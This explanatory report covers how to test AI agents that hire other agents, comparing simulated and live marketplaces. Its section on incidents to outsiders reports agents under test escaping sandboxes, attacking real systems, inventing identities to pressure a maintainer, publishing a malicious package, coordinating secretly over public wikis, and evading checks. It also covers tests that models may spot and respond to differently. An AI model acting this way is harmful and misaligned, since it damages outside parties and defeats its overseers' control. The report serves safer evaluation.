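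A tester can measure the effect of tidiness by changing only the directory entries unrelated to the job. Suppose the assistant has to get the German letters translated. Both versions of the directory have the same translators, with identical cards, and the same total number of entries. The other entries, for weather data, crypto prices and so on, are neat and complete in one version but include placeholders, copies and broken addresses in the other. If the assistant checks the returned pages in 80 of 100 runs with the neat directory and only 60 of 100 with the messy one, the difference is too large to put down to chance, and the difficulty of the job can't explain it. Suspicion of a test would be one likely cause, though the mess could also have distracted the model. Reading the model's reasoning for mentions of a test would only partly separate the two, because a model can recognise a test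 without mentioning it.

Researchers could tell the delegator in half of the runs that the market is simulated. A large change in its behaviour would show that the belief matters, but no change would be ambiguous. The delegator may not care whether the market is real, or it may have assumed all along that it wasn't. The second explanation is a serious possibility for a model that often suspects a test.

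A tester could adapt Project Deal's design to get round this without lying to the model. They could run the same job in four copies of the market and carry out the hires from one, chosen at random. The tester can then truthfully tell the delegator in all four that its choices may have real consequences. If the delegator spends or checks differently when told this than when told that everything is simulated, the results of the ordinary simulation depend partly on the model's belief that nothing is at stake.

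## What can a simulated marketplace miss?

A simulated marketplace leaves out parts of a real one, which can make the delegator look less or more capable than it is. It looks less capable if the best agents, or people, are missing from the pool. It looks more capable if the tester has opened its accounts, told it about the directory and supplied sellers that never raise their prices or pass work on to others.

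### A fixed pool of agents

A delegation score holds only for the simulated agents in the test. Suppose the best translator of old German letters in the simulated pool succeeds 70% of the time. If a real agent that succeeds 95% of the time becomes available next month, the delegator may do much better than its score suggests. It may do worse if the simulated pool contains a specialist that no real agent can match.

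The tester can measure how much a stronger agent would help by adding a stand-in that has the answer key and returns the right answer whenever the brief contains what an expert would need. If the delegator's success rate rises from 55% to 90%, the agents in the pool were limiting it, and the score will go out of date as better agents appear. If it rises only to 60%, the delegator is probably failing to hire the stand-in, briefing it badly or spoiling its work.

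A better agent may also take a while to win customers. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* describes a market in which ten simulated users asked 500 factual questions before a seventh model joined and another 500 afterwards. Each user came to favour the models that had answered correctly. Qwen3, the most accurate model on an ordinary benchmark, received 57.8% of the second 500 questions when it was there from the start, but only 36.0% when it joined halfway. The size of that gap is uncertain because, with so few users, some lucky early answers could have had a lasting effect. Popularity was also only a rough guide to quality. GPT-OSS had the lowest benchmark score of the seven models, yet it received more of the first 500 questions than Gemini 2.5 in both versions of the market.

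A delegator may keep using a familiar supplier after a better one joins the market, but it can't show this loyalty if every trial starts with no history. A one-off test may therefore make it look more capable than it would be in a changing market. To check for this, a tester could let the delegator work with one pool of suppliers for 50 jobs, add a better alternative to one of them, and count how many later jobs still go to the old supplier.

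### Sellers that respond to the buyer

A simulated seller with a fixed success rate and price behaves the same however the delegator treats it, so the simulation misses the ways real sellers can respond, such as raising prices, undercutting rivals, learning new skills or refusing a bad customer.

In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, eight language models and two simple programs competed as freelancers for 100 rounds, with 16 jobs on offer in each. A seller could not bid in a round that it spent training. The buyer was a formula that scored each bid as

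reputation^0.6 × (budget / bid)^0.4.

Suppose Kurrent Desk has a reputation of 0.8 out of 1 and asks for 90% of the buyer's budget, while its rival has a reputation of 0.6 and asks for 50%. Kurrent Desk scores 0.91 and the rival 0.97, so the rival usually wins, though the simulation adds some random noise. The market leader, GPT-OSS-120B, used a similar tactic of bidding low, winning 92.6% of its bids and charging 55% of the budget on average.

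The sellers also reacted to the market's rules. Across several versions of the simulation, publishing the previous winning prices lowered the average winning bid from 71% of the budget to 61%, because sellers undercut each other. Paying sellers based on quality instead of a flat fee raised the buyers' average utility from 0.31 to 0.66. In the main experiments, though, the sellers did no actual work, and the program drew the quality of each job from the seller's hidden skill.

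In *Diagon*, the agents do real work, and each one both buys and sells. The experiment used 234 tasks from existing benchmarks and 25 agents running on five inexpensive models. Each agent had one of five specialities. The market ran for 24 rounds, and every six rounds it removed the poorest agent and copied the richest. Surplus, the value of the work minus the computing cost, was 1.58 times as high per completed task when agents traded as when they did their own tasks. Specialisation probably explains much of this gain, since an agent equipped for data queries no longer had to edit documents.

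The buyers were poor judges of middling work. When work scored above zero but below half marks, payment correlated only weakly with quality (0.16). They also underpaid for 14% of the work that was good enough. Agents that paid sellers more fully tended to end up richer (a correlation of 0.44), though fuller payment may not have been the cause. With fixed stand-ins, a delegator that underpays good sellers looks thrifty. The tester can check whether the savings would last by letting stand-ins refuse further work or charge more after being underpaid.

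Sellers with a reputation also risk losing it. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) treats reputation as capital that brings future work, and separates how good a seller's record is from how much evidence supports it. A tester could include a stand-in that does ten cheap jobs perfectly and fails the first expensive one, then see whether the delegator checks the expensive job more carefully.

A simulated marketplace can also leave out the computation needed to hire an agent. In *Diagon*, each contract had to cover ten similar pieces of work, because a single piece didn't justify the computation used for bidding, choosing a seller and judging the result. Tomašev and colleagues similarly argue, on theoretical grounds, that an agent should do a task itself if the task is below some level of complexity. A test that counts only the seller's fee will make hiring for small jobs look more worthwhile than it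 is.

Simulated sellers may not adapt even when they are free to. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, put 100 agents in a model of the lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal, which has 762 businesses. The study covers 91 runs. In runs with 12 times as many tourists, business revenue was 4.62 times as high. About 1.5 times as many businesses made sales, and each earned about three times as much. Wages barely changed, and the agents repriced only about 0.3% of the 3,981 menu items.

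The freelancers had to name a price in every bid, while the town's business owners could leave their prices unchanged. This difference may explain why only the freelancers competed on price, though the models and markets also differed. Regmi and colleagues note that the town's menu prices were also sticky by design.

The results also depend on how long the simulation runs and which model it uses. After two simulated weeks, the agents' wealth ranking was almost the same as at the start, with a correlation of 0.964. The correlation fell to 0.832 after 12 weeks and 0.752 after 26, though only one run lasted that long. Replacing Qwen3.8-27B with gpt-oss-20b changed every outcome in the comparison and cut median wealth by 22.9%. A tester who uses adaptive sellers should therefore repeat the test with a longer run and a different model playing the sellers.

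Leaving out how sellers adapt can make a delegation score too high or too low. Competition may bring a delegator lower prices and better work, but sellers may also learn its habits and overcharge it.

### Hired agents that hire others

In most delegation tests, the stand-in does the work itself. A real remote agent may pass part of it to another agent, which may do the same. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple formula for what this could cost. If each handover loses a share *ε* of what the user wanted, the total loss after *k* handovers is

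1 − (1 − *ε*)^*k*.

With a loss of 3% each time, five handovers lose about 14% and ten lose about 26%.

Measured losses don't follow this formula closely. In *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), a strong model preserved at least 97.3% of the tested facts after six handovers, whereas a steady 3% loss per handover would have left 83%. For most message formats, most of the loss came from the first step. But in an earlier study cited in the same paper, accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages, so the damage depends heavily on the models and the task.

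Doubts may be harder to preserve than facts. *EAIR* (2026), a study of groups of agents doing office work, reports that 137 of 146 summaries at the first handover left out the uncertainty a manager had expressed. The scope of the task changed in at most 3.3% of summaries at any step. In the German letters example, the user might say that the family "probably" came from Neudorf. If Kurrent Desk's subcontractor receives this as a fact, it may misread an unclear place name as Neudorf and report it as certain.

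It can also be hard to tell who caused a failure. In an example from *RAILS* (2026), an agent has to book freight within a price limit. It asks a broker agent to find a carrier, and the broker leaves the booking to the carrier's agent. If the booking goes wrong, any of the three could be at fault. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent be responsible for all the work it accepts, including its subcontractors' work, and pass on only the permissions a subcontractor needs.

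Leaving out subcontracting usually makes the delegator look more capable, because no information is lost in an extra handoff. It can also make the delegator look less capable, if a subcontractor would have done part of the job better than the agent that hired it. To measure the effect, the tester can include one name marked as doubtful in the brief, run the same job with and without a subcontractor, and check whether the final translation still marks the name as doubtful. The tester should also record whether the delegator asks who else will see the letters.

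### Agents that make the same mistakes

A delegator may hire a second agent to check the first. This is less useful if both run on the same model and share its mistakes, a problem that *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls "monoculture collapse". If two agents each fail with probability *p*, and their failures have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance that both fail on the same job is

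*p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

Two translators that each fail 10% of the time would both fail 1% of the time if their failures were unrelated. With a correlation of 0.68, they would both fail 7.1% of the time.

That correlation comes from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), which measured it between agents on the same model answering forecasting questions. The standard formula for the equivalent number of independent agents is

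*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*),

so ten of these agents are worth about 1.4. A market of ten agents on one model was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent's 70.2%.

Hiring agents that run on different companies' models may protect a buyer from shared errors less than the buyer expects. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since an event that surprises one sensible forecaster will tend to surprise the others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites more direct evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance.

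If agents in the real market run on the same model and tend to make the same errors, scripted stand-ins that fail independently will make second opinions look too reliable and the delegator too capable. To check for this, the tester can compare two pools of agents with identical agent cards and equal success rates, one running on a single model and the other on several. If the delegator catches far fewer errors with the single-model pool, its checking depends on a variety of models that the real market may not have.

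### Accounts, identity checks and funds

A simulated marketplace usually gives the delegator a working account and some money. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) points out that an economy of AI agents needs some connection to the human economy to have value. Where the two economies connect, a delegator may have to prove its identity, sign a contract or persuade someone to fund its account.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran into this problem with RepliBench, a set of tests of whether AI agents could copy themselves to new computers. The models could rent machines from cloud providers but struggled with "know your customer" checks, which companies use to verify customers' identities. The best model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, so the results describe older models. UK AISI used simulated payment companies and cloud providers where possible, and tested the steps separately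 rather than the whole process. A model that passes most of the steps can still fail the whole process if it can't complete one of them.

Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an AI agent called Luna, is a more recent example. Luna made nearly all the decisions about planning and stock, but people at Andon Labs, the company behind it, signed the lease and helped with permits, according to SFist (2026). The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes an attempted purchase after the shop opened, while Luna was offline. The employee couldn't accept any form of payment because nobody had authorised it. About two weeks of emails followed, with failed payment links and contradictory instructions.

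Leaving out these obstacles makes the delegator look more capable of acting without help. Omitting them is reasonable if a user will open and fund the account anyway. Otherwise, the tester can start the delegator with no account and add a simulated identity check. The delegator should ask the user to complete the check, and the tester should count that as a success that needed human help, separately from jobs the delegator finished alone.

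### People for hire

Most simulated marketplaces contain only AI agents, but a delegator may also be able to hire people. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 listings on RentAHuman in February 2026. About a third came through software connections rather than the website, though a person may have been behind some of those. The median pay was $25 per worker. The listings drew 50,953 applications, but the site marked only 37 of them as completed. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cautions that early figures from this one site may not apply to other places or times.

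Agents have also recruited regular staff. When Andon Labs' café needed a barista, its lead agent advertised the job, read applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers, according to Fortune (2026). Luna hired two full-time workers for the shop, but Andon Labs is their legal employer.

Leaving people out of a simulated marketplace makes the delegator look less capable, because a person can do physical work and may understand things that no agent in the pool does. For example, someone in the user's home town might visit an archive and photograph a missing letter. People also take longer than agents, ask questions and turn down work. A tester can recruit paid volunteers who know they are working for an AI system, give them a harmless task and compare the delegator's results with and without them. The test has to run for days, because a worker may be away when a message arrives, and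 a delegator that gives up after five minutes would miss the reply.

### Would the delegator have looked for help?

If the prompt says a directory is available, the test can't show whether the delegator would have looked for one. An agent also may not use a tool it has. The agents in the Pokhara simulation changed a price only about 18 times in about 28,000 tool calls per run, and DecisionBench's delegators rarely hired anyone even though they had a tool for it.

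A tester can measure initiative by giving the same tasks under three conditions. In the first, the prompt describes the directory and suggests using it. In the second, the directory is one of many tools and the prompt doesn't mention it. In the third, the delegator can find it only by searching. Suppose the delegation gain is 15 percentage points in the first condition, and the delegator finds the directory on a random 20% of tasks in the third. If the directory helps just as much whenever the delegator finds it, the gain there is only

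0.20 × 15 = 3 points.

The first condition overstates how capable a delegator is when it hasn't been told to hire help. But it is the right condition for estimating what someone could achieve by giving that instruction, so the tester should report the conditions separately.

### Which parts of delegation do the testbeds cover?

Tomašev and colleagues divide delegation into nine technical elements, which make a useful checklist, although nobody has shown that the list is complete. The testbeds described so far cover them unevenly:

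| Element | What the delegator has to do | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Task decomposition | Split a job into parts that others can do and the buyer can check | Partial: MS-Eval, with subagents |
| Task assignment | Match each part to a suitable agent | Good: DecisionBench, SSR-AgentBench, *Diagon* |
| Multi-objective optimisation | Balance quality, cost, speed and privacy | Partial: EcoAgent-Bench covers cost, but not privacy |
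| Adaptive coordination | Change the plan or the agent when something goes wrong | Slight: Chu and Huang's scenarios |
| Monitoring | Follow the work while it is under way | Slight: paid checks in the same scenarios |
| Trust and reputation | Use past results to decide whom to trust | Partial: *Diagon*, Choi and colleagues' experiment |
| Permission handling | Limit what a hired agent can see and do | Partial: TrustFork for file changes, APort Vault for payments |
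| Verifiable completion | Check the result before accepting it | Partial: *Diagon*, *Lost in Delegation* |
| Security | Resist dishonest agents and hidden instructions | Partial: TrustFork, Magentic Marketplace |

The testbeds mostly measure the choice of agent and the finished work, and cover little of what happens in between. Tomašev and colleagues want a delegator to replace a failing agent when the damage is reversible, and to stop or ask a person when it isn't. Current agents may find this difficult. In the Pokhara simulation, about 97% of the main model's invitations to talk failed, mostly because of a limit on simultaneous conversations. The agents received a clear error message thousands of times without measurably changing their behaviour.

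A test in which every stand-in finishes its job will not show how the delegator copes when a hire goes wrong, so it may make the delegator look too capable. The tester can have one stand-in fall silent halfway through a job and another ask for more money, then record whether the delegator waits, pays, cancels or hires someone else. Testers also need to examine the combined result of all the hires, because a harmful purpose may be visible only when pieces of work that each looked harmless are put together.

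### Why the score is not a bound

Evaluators would like to treat a test score as the least a delegator can do, or as the most. It is neither if these omissions remain. Take a delegator that succeeds 40% of the time alone and 55% in the test, where it hands every task to an agent with a 55% success rate. If the real market has an equally easy-to-find agent that succeeds 80% of the time, the delegator's rate would be 80%. If the market has nothing better than the test did, and the delegator fails the identity check half the time and then works alone, its rate would be

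0.5 × 55% + 0.5 × 40% = 47.5%.

With both changes, the rate would be 60%. The test score of 55% can't show which of these cases applies.

A tester can get closer to an upper limit by supplying a near-perfect stand-in, a funded account, people for hire and a prompt that recommends the directory. The tester can get closer to a lower limit by leaving the delegator to find the directory and open an account, and by filling the pool with weak agents that make the same mistakes and sometimes abandon a job. Both results would still be estimates, since a real seller may do something that neither version includes.

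## When should delegation be tested offline, and when live?

Testers should do most of their work offline, where they can repeat a trial thousands of times without affecting anyone else. A live test is worth its risks when the result would change a real decision, such as whether to release a model, and the test requires real sellers. Even then, a small live sample is usually enough to check the offline results.

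### Five settings, from closed to open

The ratings in this table are rough judgements, and they assume that the tester has sealed the first two settings off from the internet.

| Setting | Realism | Risk to outsiders | Cost | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted stand-ins | Low: they can't discuss a job | Very low | Lowest | Highest: a saved seed replays every seller |
| Local models as stand-ins | Medium: they talk and make natural mistakes | Very low | Hardware, but no fee per call | High while the tester keeps the weights and software |
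| Hosted models behind a fixed interface | Medium to high: they can be much stronger | Low, but the job's text goes to another company | A fee for every call | Medium, until the company changes or withdraws the model |
| Controlled sellers with tiny real payments | Real payment system, simulated sellers | Low to medium | Small payments and network fees | Medium: the tester can't reset the payment network |
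| Real remote agents with spending limits | Highest | Highest | Sellers' fees and staff to watch the runs | Lowest |

With hosted models, the tester's server always shows the delegator the same cards and message format but passes each job to a model run by another company. With controlled sellers, the tester still supplies the stand-in sellers, but the delegator pays them real money. The payment half of the Agent Money Benchmark worked this way, while the research half used live data. Controlled sellers may be simple scripts, so local models can be a better test of how well a delegator explains a job.

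A test that calls a hosted model isn't offline, even if everything else in the marketplace is simulated. That includes tests where only the delegator or the grader is hosted, as in most of the experiments described so far. Once the delegator's model is no longer available, a tester can't rerun the delegator, even if every seller is scripted and can be replayed exactly.

### What agents under test have done to outsiders

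UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test from July 2026 in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. UK AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools. It counted 19 unapproved actions aimed at real people and organisations, spread across 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

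OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents' prompt listed the networks to attack and some systems that were off limits. But it didn't specify what the agents were allowed to do on the open internet.

A test can also be live by mistake. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models broke into real systems, belonging to three organisations. The prompt said that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment, had left the connection open. One invented target had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked that site in four runs, reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, and carried on after recognising that the system was real.

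A tester who invents sellers could cause the same accident by giving one a real company's address. Kurrent Desk's sample card avoids this because its address ends in ".example", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register it.

In another of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried and failed to get money for a phone number in several ways, then found a free email provider that would accept it. The package ran on 15 real systems before PyPI removed it. A spending limit would not have prevented this, since the agent got what it needed for free. A $5 limit in a live delegation test protects the tester's money but doesn't stop the delegator from deceiving a seller or sending a thousand messages.

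Even a correctly configured sandbox can fail. OpenAI's models escaped from one through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion to models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that recent Claude models in a deliberately weakened sandbox used files or credentials from outside it in 3.1% to 39% of scenarios, with the newest model at the low end.

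This probably applies less to an agent that is hiring a translator, because cybersecurity tests reward agents for getting round obstacles, and these models ran without their usual safeguards. But agents have also caused trouble in ordinary research tasks. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes agents that discovered they could edit public wikis and spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages there to work together on a web research benchmark. According to the Fortune reporter Nolan (2026), OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had taken over a German wiki until Reuters reported it. By late September, the company had notified dozens of outside parties about its models' activity. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that some of the websites belonged to governments and universities,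 partly because research tasks often send models to official sources.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) warns that agents often look for another way to finish when a task is impossible or its target is offline. If a delegation test includes such tasks on purpose, for instance to see whether the delegator admits that no seller can read a page, those tasks should be run in a sealed marketplace.

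### Confidential material

A delegator can also harm its own user by sending a seller too much information. *PrivScope* (2026) describes how agents that pass part of a job to a cloud model may include information left over from earlier tasks or personal details that the job doesn't need. A detail can also be more exact than necessary. For example, a translator of old letters might need to know which decade they come from, but not the user's grandmother's date of birth.

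Agents can give information away without sending any files. *SPILLage* (2026) counts irrelevant personal information that an observer could learn from an agent's actions on real websites, even when nobody is trying to trick the agent. A directory search for "translator for letters about a disputed inheritance" would reveal the dispute before the delegator hired anyone.

*AgentCIScope* (2026) found pervasive leaks among 12 agents on 936 tasks. The researchers kept only tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol had already leaked something, so leaks are likely to be rarer in ordinary work. The agents protected passwords and explicit identifiers far better than contextual and behavioural information. Running each task five times exposed leaks that a single run had missed. If a delegator leaks a particular fact in 10% of runs, five runs have a 41% chance of revealing the leak at least once.

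Live tests can also leak the test material. OpenAI found that agents in its research environment had sent out training and evaluation data while using outside services, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). In 53 known cases, user-provided images ended up on image-hosting sites. If a benchmark's tasks and answers leak, later models may train on them and score higher than their ability warrants. Testers should therefore limit live tests to material they would be willing to publish, and retire the tasks afterwards.

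Testers can measure leaks offline by putting invented secrets in the delegator's files and saving every message it sends to the stand-ins. A simple search will find any secret that the delegator passed on word for word, but a person or a model has to look for paraphrases.

### How quickly do live services change?

Researchers first ran into this problem with tools. StableToolBench, from 2024, is a virtual server that returns stored responses, so a test doesn't depend on whether the original services still work. More recent tests often use tools that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to find and call outside software.

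Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, sent test requests to 59 real MCP tools eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven of the tools, or about 12%, changed their responses even though the researchers had fixed the version numbers. Suppose that each of ten live sellers had the same chance of changing over such a period, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would change is

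1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 0.72.

Remote agents may change more often than tools, since their owners can also switch models.

To detect such changes, a tester can save each seller's answers to some trial jobs and repeat those jobs before every batch of runs. If a change affects a random 5% of jobs and is obvious when it does, 32 trial jobs would reveal it 81% of the time. But in *ProbeID*, two altered tools always passed because none of the test requests reached the part that had changed. A language model's wording also varies from run to run, so the tester would have to compare the answers' grades rather than look for identical text, which takes more trial jobs.

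Some services never work in the first place. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) notes that researchers can't start most published MCP servers without extra work. One project collected 64,611 servers and had AI agents repair them, after which it could test 37,288.

Making a test stable usually means leaving out part of the real market. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) started with 5,588 server configurations and ended with 70 servers. The researchers excluded those that required access keys and packaged the rest to run the same way on any computer. *MCPVerse* (2025) includes more live services, such as flight booking, and favours established providers, but its researchers warn that the number of tools may change. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) criticises earlier MCP benchmarks for assuming that tools stay the same.

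A closed market can still include unexpected failures. In *ComplexMCP*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) built simulated apps in which a single random seed sets both the starting data and the tool failures. A tester could use the same method to take a seller offline halfway through a job and repeat that failure exactly for every delegator.

Live runs can also affect each other. In the UK AISI test, one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A delegator on a live market might leave ratings that influence the next delegator's choice, and the tester can't reset those ratings. Running the delegators in a random order at least prevents the same one from always going first.

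### What to archive

To repeat a test later, or to work out why its result changed, the tester should save:

- the agent cards and search results, in the order in which the delegator saw them
- the model weights, software and settings for local stand-ins, and recorded answers from hosted or live ones
- all prices, budgets and stated task values
- the random seeds
- full logs of messages, tool calls, payments and network traffic, with times
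- the delegator's exact model version and prompt, along with the grader and the answer key.

Saving a seed may not be enough if the script draws a new random number for each request. A delegator that contacts one extra seller will then shift every later draw, and the good translator may fail on a page where it would otherwise have succeeded. The tester can avoid this by drawing the results in advance, as Chu and Huang did, and saving the list.

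Logs also protect outsiders. Anthropic found its three incidents by searching old transcripts. It initially reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

### The case for going live

A simulated marketplace contains only the problems its designer thought of, and the omissions described earlier can make a score too high or too low. UK AISI allowed internet access to learn what the models could do with the resources of a capable human attacker. Without that access, the test could have understated the danger. The incident was also informative because UK AISI had not previously seen deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

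Both organisations still allow internet access in some tests. UK AISI now requires testers to justify it each time and is building finer controls on which sites an agent can reach. Anthropic's default for cybersecurity tests is no internet access, but it allows exceptions after working out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds.

Once testers know about a problem, they can often study it offline. Anthropic later deliberately trained a model on tasks that rewarded cheating, then placed it in scenarios based partly on these incidents. Another language model simulated every tool's response. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies. Project Swap's re-runs are a milder example of the same approach.

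### A staged procedure

1. **Run many trials offline.** Give each delegator several hundred tasks with scripted and local stand-ins. Before going live, write down the ranking and the types of failure you expect to see.
2. **Rehearse with controlled sellers.** Use tiny real payments to check the spending limit, the network blocks and the stop button. Anthropic also recommends having the model under test try to escape the sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access, before the evaluation starts.
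3. **Run a small live sample.** Draw perhaps 50 harmless tasks at random from the offline set. Let the delegator contact only sellers that have agreed to take part, and have a monitor watch each run and stop it if the delegator goes out of bounds.
4. **Compare the two sets of results.** Look at how the delegators rank and why they fail, as well as how often they succeed.

Anthropic advises testers to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. If a claim is false, the model may conclude that the real systems it finds are part of a simulation. In the prompt for a live delegation test, testers should also state plainly that the sellers and the money are real.

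Suppose that five delegators take both tests. They form ten pairs, and the offline and live results put eight of those pairs in the same order. Kendall's tau, a common measure of agreement between rankings, is then

(8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6.

Two unrelated rankings of five delegators would agree at least this well about 12% of the time, so the agreement is only modest evidence that the offline test predicts the live one.

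Live scores are also noisy. With 50 tasks and a success rate of 60%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* cites spreads of 18.9 points between repeated tool-use tests of one set-up. To estimate how much disagreement luck would cause, the tester can pick 50 tasks at random from the offline results, rank the delegators on those, and repeat a thousand times. If the live ranking differs from the full offline ranking more than nearly all of these sample rankings do, luck is unlikely to explain the difference.

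The failure types show where to look for the cause. Here are invented results for one delegator:

| Result | 400 offline runs | 50 live runs |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 280 (70%) | 30 (60%) |
| Hired a poor agent | 60 (15%) | 5 (10%) |
| Gave a poor brief | 24 (6%) | 3 (6%) |
| Accepted bad work | 36 (9%) | 3 (6%) |
| Couldn't reach or pay any seller | 0 | 9 (18%) |

In the 41 live runs in which the delegator hired someone, it succeeded 73% of the time, close to its offline rate of 70%. So the offline test seems to have measured choosing, briefing and checking fairly well, but did not capture problems with reaching and paying sellers. The tester can check this explanation by adding dead addresses and failed payments to the simulated marketplace and running it again. A drop in the offline rate to about 60% would support it.

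Other differences between offline and live results would point to other faults. If every delegator does about 15 points worse on the live market but the ranking stays the same, the offline test is still useful for comparing delegators but overstates how often they will succeed. If one delegator drops from first place to fourth because it believed false claims on agent cards, the simulated directory contained too few false claims. If all of them do better live, the real sellers may be more skilled than the simulated ones, or the sellers that agreed to take part may be unusually good. A delegator that checks returned work much more carefully in one setting than in the other may be reacting to signs that it is being tested.

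If the offline and live tests agree, that supports the offline results only for harmless tasks on that market at that time. It is little evidence about dangerous tasks, which shouldn't be tested live at all.

Because sellers change, the tester may want to repeat the live sample every few months. If a delegator's live success rate falls from 60% to 40% on new tasks of similar difficulty, the tester can rerun it on the archived marketplace. If its offline score has also fallen, the delegator has probably changed, perhaps because its provider updated the model. If its offline score is unchanged, a change in the market is the more likely cause.
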